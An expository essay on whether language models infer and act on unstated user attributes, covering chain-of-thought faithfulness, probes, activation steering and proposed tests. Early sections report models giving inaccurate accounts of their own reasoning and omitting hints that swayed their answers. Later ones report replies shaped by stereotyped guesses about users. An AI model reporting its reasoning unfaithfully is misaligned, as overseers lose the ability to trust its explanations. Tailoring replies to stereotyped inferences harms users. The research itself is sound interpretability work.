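Written reasoning can improve an answer without describing how the model reached it, partly because extra text gives the network more room to compute, whatever its content. When Greenblatt added uninformative text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after each question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Claude Opus 4's rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions. Part of the benefit of written reasoning may come from this extra computation.

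In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers should treat the network's internal states as the reasoning and the written steps as a partial report of it. Wang notes that most experiments change the words, the internal states and the amount of computation at once, so researchers can't tell which one improved accuracy. A fair test would keep the amount of computation fixed and change one written step. If the answer then changes to match, the model was using that step.

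In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59. One part of the network roughly estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school, because it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

Another Anthropic study from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often this kind of omission happens. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A, and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

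When GPT-4 explains that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne, the explanation shows that it has the relevant fact, but not that the fact led to the answer. To test whether it did, a researcher could adapt the hint experiment by adding a strong clue to a profile, such as a username that contains a local team's nickname. If the clue changes the inferred city and the explanation still mentions only ferries and tolls, the explanation is incomplete.

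Explanations are more trustworthy when the answer has to depend on them. Wang makes an exception for systems that enforce this dependence, for example by passing the written steps to a separate program that calculates the answer.

### Systems that work in stages

Some attribute-inference systems impose a similar structure. They extract clues from a profile, store them, and draw conclusions from the stored clues, rather than answering after a single reading. On SynthPAI, GraphProfiler scored 86.7% with GPT-4o, compared with 70.6% for GPT-4o without such stages in Yan and colleagues' test.

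Some of the staged system's advantage may come from differences between the tests, because the two teams chose different questions and scoring rules. The staged system also uses far more computation, since it calls the language model many times. To find out what the stages contribute, a researcher would have to give the same model the same profiles and let it use as much computation on one long reading.

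Splitting the inference into stages can also cause errors if a stage passes on too little information. Suppose the first stage is 60% sure that a nurse lives in the expensive port and 40% sure of the cheaper rival. As before, 80% of nurses in the port and 30% in the rival are in the higher pay band. If the first stage passes on only the name of the port, the next stage will estimate an 80% chance of the higher band. The correct figure is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60%. A single reading that accounts for both cities could avoid this mistake.

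In a staged system, an observer can at least see which intermediate conclusions each stage passes to the next. The system also keeps a lasting record of the writer, but stores it outside the network, in a graph or a set of notes. The language model that fills in this record may retain nothing about the writer between calls.

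## Whether models use inferred attributes when nobody asks

Nearly all the results so far come from experiments that asked a model about the writer. A correct answer to "Where does this writer live?" shows that the model can infer the city, but not that it does so while predicting the next word of a comment or answering a question about when to take a tablet. An author model by definition affects those outputs, so experiments on them are the most direct evidence available.

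In the 2024 experiment with dating profiles, GPT-3.5 got the writer's gender right 86% of the time. Its probability estimates for education and ethnicity were also much better than a baseline that used only how common each answer is, but its estimates for age and sexual orientation were not. On student essays too recent to be in its training data, it still got gender right 80% of the time. However, each text came with a question, such as "Is the author of the preceding text male or female?", so these results don't show whether GPT-3.5 uses such attributes when nobody asks.

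A commenter on that experiment described two ways a network might produce such answers. It might detect signs of gender in its early layers and pass the result to all the later ones, which would probably affect many kinds of replies. Or it might have a specialised mechanism that runs only when the prompt asks about gender, or that finishes too late for any other part of the network to use the result. Either kind of network could score 86%, but only the first would have anything like an author model.

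### Reading an attribute from the activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe uses these activations to predict an attribute.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built the probes for Llama-2-Chat that Garg later re-examined. Each probe took a list of 5,120 activations, multiplied each one by a learned weight, and converted the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the user had a low socioeconomic status. A word-counting classifier applies the same formula to word counts.

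They trained two kinds of probe. For the reading probes, they added "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the conversation and took the activations at the end of that phrase. The model was therefore about to complete a statement describing the user, which is close to being asked about the user. For the control probes, they took the activations at the end of the user's message, when nothing had prompted the model to describe anyone.

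The control probes were right 91% to 96% of the time, but this is weak evidence that the model infers attributes unasked, because Garg's word-based classifier did slightly better. That classifier did about as well with only the imaginary users' messages, so the clues didn't depend on the chatbot's replies.

A probe may succeed because it does the inferring itself. Suppose the activations record only that a text contains the words "ferry", "toll" and "nights". A probe trained on texts with known pay bands will learn a weight for each word and add the weights up to predict the pay band, even though the network doesn't represent it.

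A network may compute an attribute without using it. Imagine a layer with two activations, where the second is 1 if the user works nights and 0 otherwise, and no later layer uses the second. A probe could predict from that activation with perfect accuracy who works nights, yet changing it from 1 to 0 would leave every reply the same. To find out whether a network uses an activation, a researcher has to change it and check whether the output changes.

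### Changing the activations

Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two replies to each question, pushing the activations towards opposite groups, and asked GPT-4 to match the replies to the groups, which guessing would get right half the time.

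| Attribute | Correct with control probes | Correct with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% |

The reading probes predicted attributes better but changed replies less reliably, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction affects replies. For socioeconomic status, though, the difference in changing replies was only one question out of 30. Some changes affected the facts in a reply as well as its tone. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After a push towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

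Garg's objection doesn't apply here, because the text of the conversation stays the same. But pushing the activations may add an idea to the reply without changing what the model represents about the user. If the direction for low status only promotes words about saving money, the reply will look suited to a poorer user even if the model normally doesn't use the user's status. The experiment shows that these activations can affect replies when pushed hard enough, but not that they ordinarily do.

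Chen and colleagues also had 19 people use the chatbot with a dashboard that displayed the probes' output. After six turns, the dashboard correctly identified 78% of their ages, genders and education levels. Answering "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have done better, at about 86%, because all the participants had degrees, 11 were women, and almost certainly all were between 18 and 64, which counts as one age group.

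The dashboard's errors are more informative. It classed one man as a woman when he had said nothing explicit about his gender, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. The probe was wrong about him but matched how the chatbot was treating him. Chen and colleagues saw this several times, though they didn't report how often. The match suggests that the model had inferred the wrong gender and was using it in an ordinary reply about clothes. But a few words in his messages could also have led separately to the dress suggestions and the probe's error.

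### Real conversations

The conversations behind Chen and colleagues' probes were synthetic. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used about 27,000 real chats, along with about 31,000 adversarial prompts. They studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 13 attributes, including gender, continent, education and income. Their method has four steps:

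1. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, and recorded how probable it made each answer.
2. They compressed the activations from the end of the conversation, before any question, into 128 numbers.
3. They fed these numbers into the activations of a second copy of the model, which saw the question but not the conversation.
4. They adjusted the compression until the second copy's answers resembled the first copy's.

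The 128 numbers then contain much of what the model needs to answer as if it had read the conversation. Only about a fifth of this representation varied from user to user. The rest was shared and corresponded, though with low confidence, to a middle-income European man.

Each edit shifted the representation from the average for one group towards the average for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the model's answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 21% for an equally large shift calculated from the uncompressed activations and 13% for a random shift. The edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

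These figures show that researchers can change a model's answers to questions about its user. The evidence that such edits affect other replies is weaker. In printed examples, an edit changed a film recommendation or the protagonist of a story. The change of protagonist is weak evidence because the character isn't the user, and the edit may have made one gender more prominent in whatever the model wrote. The study also found that the user's apparent intent affects whether a model refuses a request, but intent is a different kind of attribute from location or income.

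Holmov and colleagues also tested whether planted cues are a good substitute for natural ones. They put statements or stereotypes about the user in front of ordinary requests and trained probes on the resulting prompts. These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar texts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Because nobody knew the truth about the users in the natural conversations, the model's own answers about them served as the correct labels. The comparison did not include a word-counting classifier, so part of the 0.7 may again come from the wording alone.

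This is a reason to be careful with studies that plant cues, including those below. The natural conversations have a different drawback for studying chained inference, since nobody recorded how a reader would work out each attribute. Some attributes take only one step to infer, such as the continent of a user who writes in Portuguese about São Paulo.

### Removing the signal

Removing an internal signal tests ordinary use better than adding one, because if a cue then stops affecting replies, its effect probably depended on that signal. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five models on matched conversations with and without an implicit demographic cue. They found an internal signal that correlated with how much the models' recommendations changed (up to 0.87). Removing this signal could suppress the cue's influence,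 often more effectively than instructing the model to ignore demographics.

This is the best evidence so far that models use what they have inferred about a user even when nobody asks about that user. The model received a hint, represented something about it internally, and made different recommendations as a result. However, in some models and for some attributes, removing the influence of one cue also disturbed others.

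When several cues appeared together, their internal signals largely combined, but their effects on the output did not simply add up. Ordinary pooling can produce this pattern without any reasoning about how the cues interact. Suppose a recommendation starts with a probability of 50%, and each of two cues adds 2 to the logarithm of its odds. One cue raises the probability to 88%, and both raise it to 98%. The second cue adds only 10 percentage points, compared with 38 for the first, even though both add the same amount to the log odds.

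### Miso soup, beer and clothing design

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, chose the cues themselves, so they knew what information the models had about each user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each conversation, a simulated user asked for advice six times, mentioning foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some items were neutral, such as bread, while others were stereotypically associated with one of 12 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. For example, miso soup was a cue for being Asian, beer for being male, and friends' jokes about laziness for low socioeconomic status.

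They measured the effect in four ways. They used probes, and they checked which group the model made most probable after the same kind of unfinished sentence that Chen and colleagues had used. They also asked the model directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, for instance by requesting books or movies that represent people from the user's background. The indirect questions are the closest to ordinary use, but a request that mentions "my background" still prompts the model to infer it.

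All three models inferred attributes from the stereotyped items, especially gender and race. For some groups, this happened even when the user had first stated a different identity. In one example, a man discusses hobbies such as clothing design, and Google's Gemma 2 then treats him as a woman. Pushing the activations towards the stated identity largely corrected such errors.

A good author model would hardly let a hobby outweigh the statement "I am a man", which should settle the question of gender. A representation that six hobbies can overturn is more like a running total of cues. Neutral conversation also weakened it. After six rounds about things like bread and water, Gemma still assigned the highest probability to the stated gender in only 69% of cases. For socioeconomic status, which had just two options, the figure was at least 99% in every model.

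Some models wouldn't name a user's group when asked, although the probes and probabilities showed that they had retained it. *Truesight* anticipates this problem and suggests that training may teach a chat model that announcing people's demographics is rude. A refusal to guess is therefore not evidence that a model has inferred nothing.

The cues were as simple as possible, since each item points to a group in one step and six items for the same group can be pooled by adding. A table of words and weights could make the same inferences, and would probably make the same mistake about the man who likes clothing design.

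### Five routes from clue to reply

*IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) required models to infer a user's attributes and then apply them to a different question. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 test items, each with a conversation history, a new question from the same user and a reference answer. In one item, the user mentions flying first class and later asks whether they will join a carpool to save on travel costs. The reference answer is no, partly because the user has a high income.

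The items covered 12 kinds of attribute and 10 tasks, from recommending products to predicting what the user would do. Peng and colleagues compared five routes, which differ in what the model writes about the user before it replies:

| Route | Attributes the model writes down first |
|---|---|
| Direct response | None |
| Full attributes | All 12 |
| Attribute filter | All 12, then the relevant ones |
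| Task-related | Only the relevant ones |
| Type-guided | Which kinds are relevant, then their values |

Averaged over six models, the type-guided route worked best and the task-related route came close behind. Stronger models depended less on the route, but even they did clearly worse when they responded directly. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 49.9 over all the routes, compared with 13.5 for random answers. (The scale combines different measures for different tasks, so it is mainly useful for ranking.)

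Writing down the relevant attributes probably helps because the model can then use them as if the text had stated them, as with two-step trivia questions. The extra text alone can't fully explain the benefit, because listing all 12 attributes gave less consistent results than naming a few. If written attributes do help in this way, the models of 2024 often failed to apply what they could infer about a user unless they wrote it down first. That would be evidence against a strong author model in those systems.

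However, every route, including the direct one, instructed the model to use the history to respond "in a personalized way". The study therefore measures how well models use inferred attributes on request, but provides little evidence of how often they do so without being asked.

Peng and colleagues drew each user's attributes at random, but used GPT-4o to write the clues and determine what a person with those attributes would want. People inferred attribute values with 62% precision, compared with 66% for GPT-4o and 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only one person read each history, and a language model might be more likely than a person to infer the intended attribute from some of the clues. For example, one user's comparison of a checklist to the script of a blockbuster is meant to show that they are a film enthusiast.

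Peng and colleagues built the histories one exchange at a time, each meant to reveal one attribute. First-class travel indicates a high income, borrowing hay bales indicates a rural home, and asking for a free app indicates a low income. Each of these inferences takes one step. A model would be chaining if it inferred a high income from first-class travel and then concluded that the user wouldn't carpool, but it could also associate first-class travel directly with not carpooling. Its direct answer doesn't show which it did. No item requires the model to infer the user's home before their income, and the only options for the home are urban and rural.

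### A proposal to measure inference during prediction

Each of these studies begins with a list of attributes to look for. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes, but does not test, a way to measure everything a model infers about an author, including attributes nobody thought to list.

It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that convert a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. The nonzero features are often easy to interpret. For example, one might be active when a text concerns San Francisco. A researcher would run the model on many texts by one author, written on different days and about different topics, and keep the features that are active in all of them. Gwern calls this set a persona.

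The researcher would then force the model to keep author X's persona active while it predicts text by author Y. If the model normally uses what it infers about the author, its predictions should get worse, and the size of the loss measures how much those inferences help. Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as an example of a possible loss. Over a comment of 1,000 characters, that is 10 bits, which would make Y's actual words about a thousand times less probable. Telling the model Y's age, sex and location should then recover some of the loss, and the rest would be due to subtler attributes. Gwern expects a few basic facts to account for most of the benefit.

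This method is attractive because nobody asks the model anything. The model only predicts text, as it learned to do in its initial training, so the author's attributes matter only if they affect its predictions. But forcing any unusual set of features on a network may damage its predictions, so the experiment would need a control with equally strong features unrelated to the author. Some writers also return often to the same subjects, and their persona would include those subjects. A large loss would show that the model uses what it infers about authors, but not whether it inferred those attributes by lookup or by a chain.

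### A chained version of these tests

The studies provide good evidence that models make unprompted use of attributes a user has only implied, at least when those attributes can be inferred from one phrase or a few hints combined. Nobody has yet tested in this way whether models also use attributes that take a chain of reasoning to infer.

The comments about seasons could be adapted for such a test. A user mentions that it is July and winter is dragging on, and asks for help with an email. Several messages later, they ask when to plant tomatoes. The right month depends on the hemisphere, which neither "winter" nor "July" reveals alone. Researchers could apply a linear probe while the model is writing the email, before the user mentions gardening. If the activations represented only the separate words, the probe could get at most three of the four combinations of season and month right. Getting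 all four right would show that the network had already combined the clues.

The researchers could then replace the representation of one hemisphere with that of the other and see whether the planting advice shifts by about half a year. Inferring the hemisphere requires combining only two clues, so success would be a first step. A stricter version could use the ferry comment and test whether the inferred city affects the prices or pay in the model's answers.

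The choice of model would matter a great deal. These experiments require access to a model's activations, and Chen, Holmov, Neplenbroek and their colleagues all used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Models this small tend to be poor at reasoning through several steps without writing them down. GPT-6 Astra appears to manage four or five such steps, so it is a much better candidate for making chained inferences unasked, but only people with access to its activations could run the internal part of the test.
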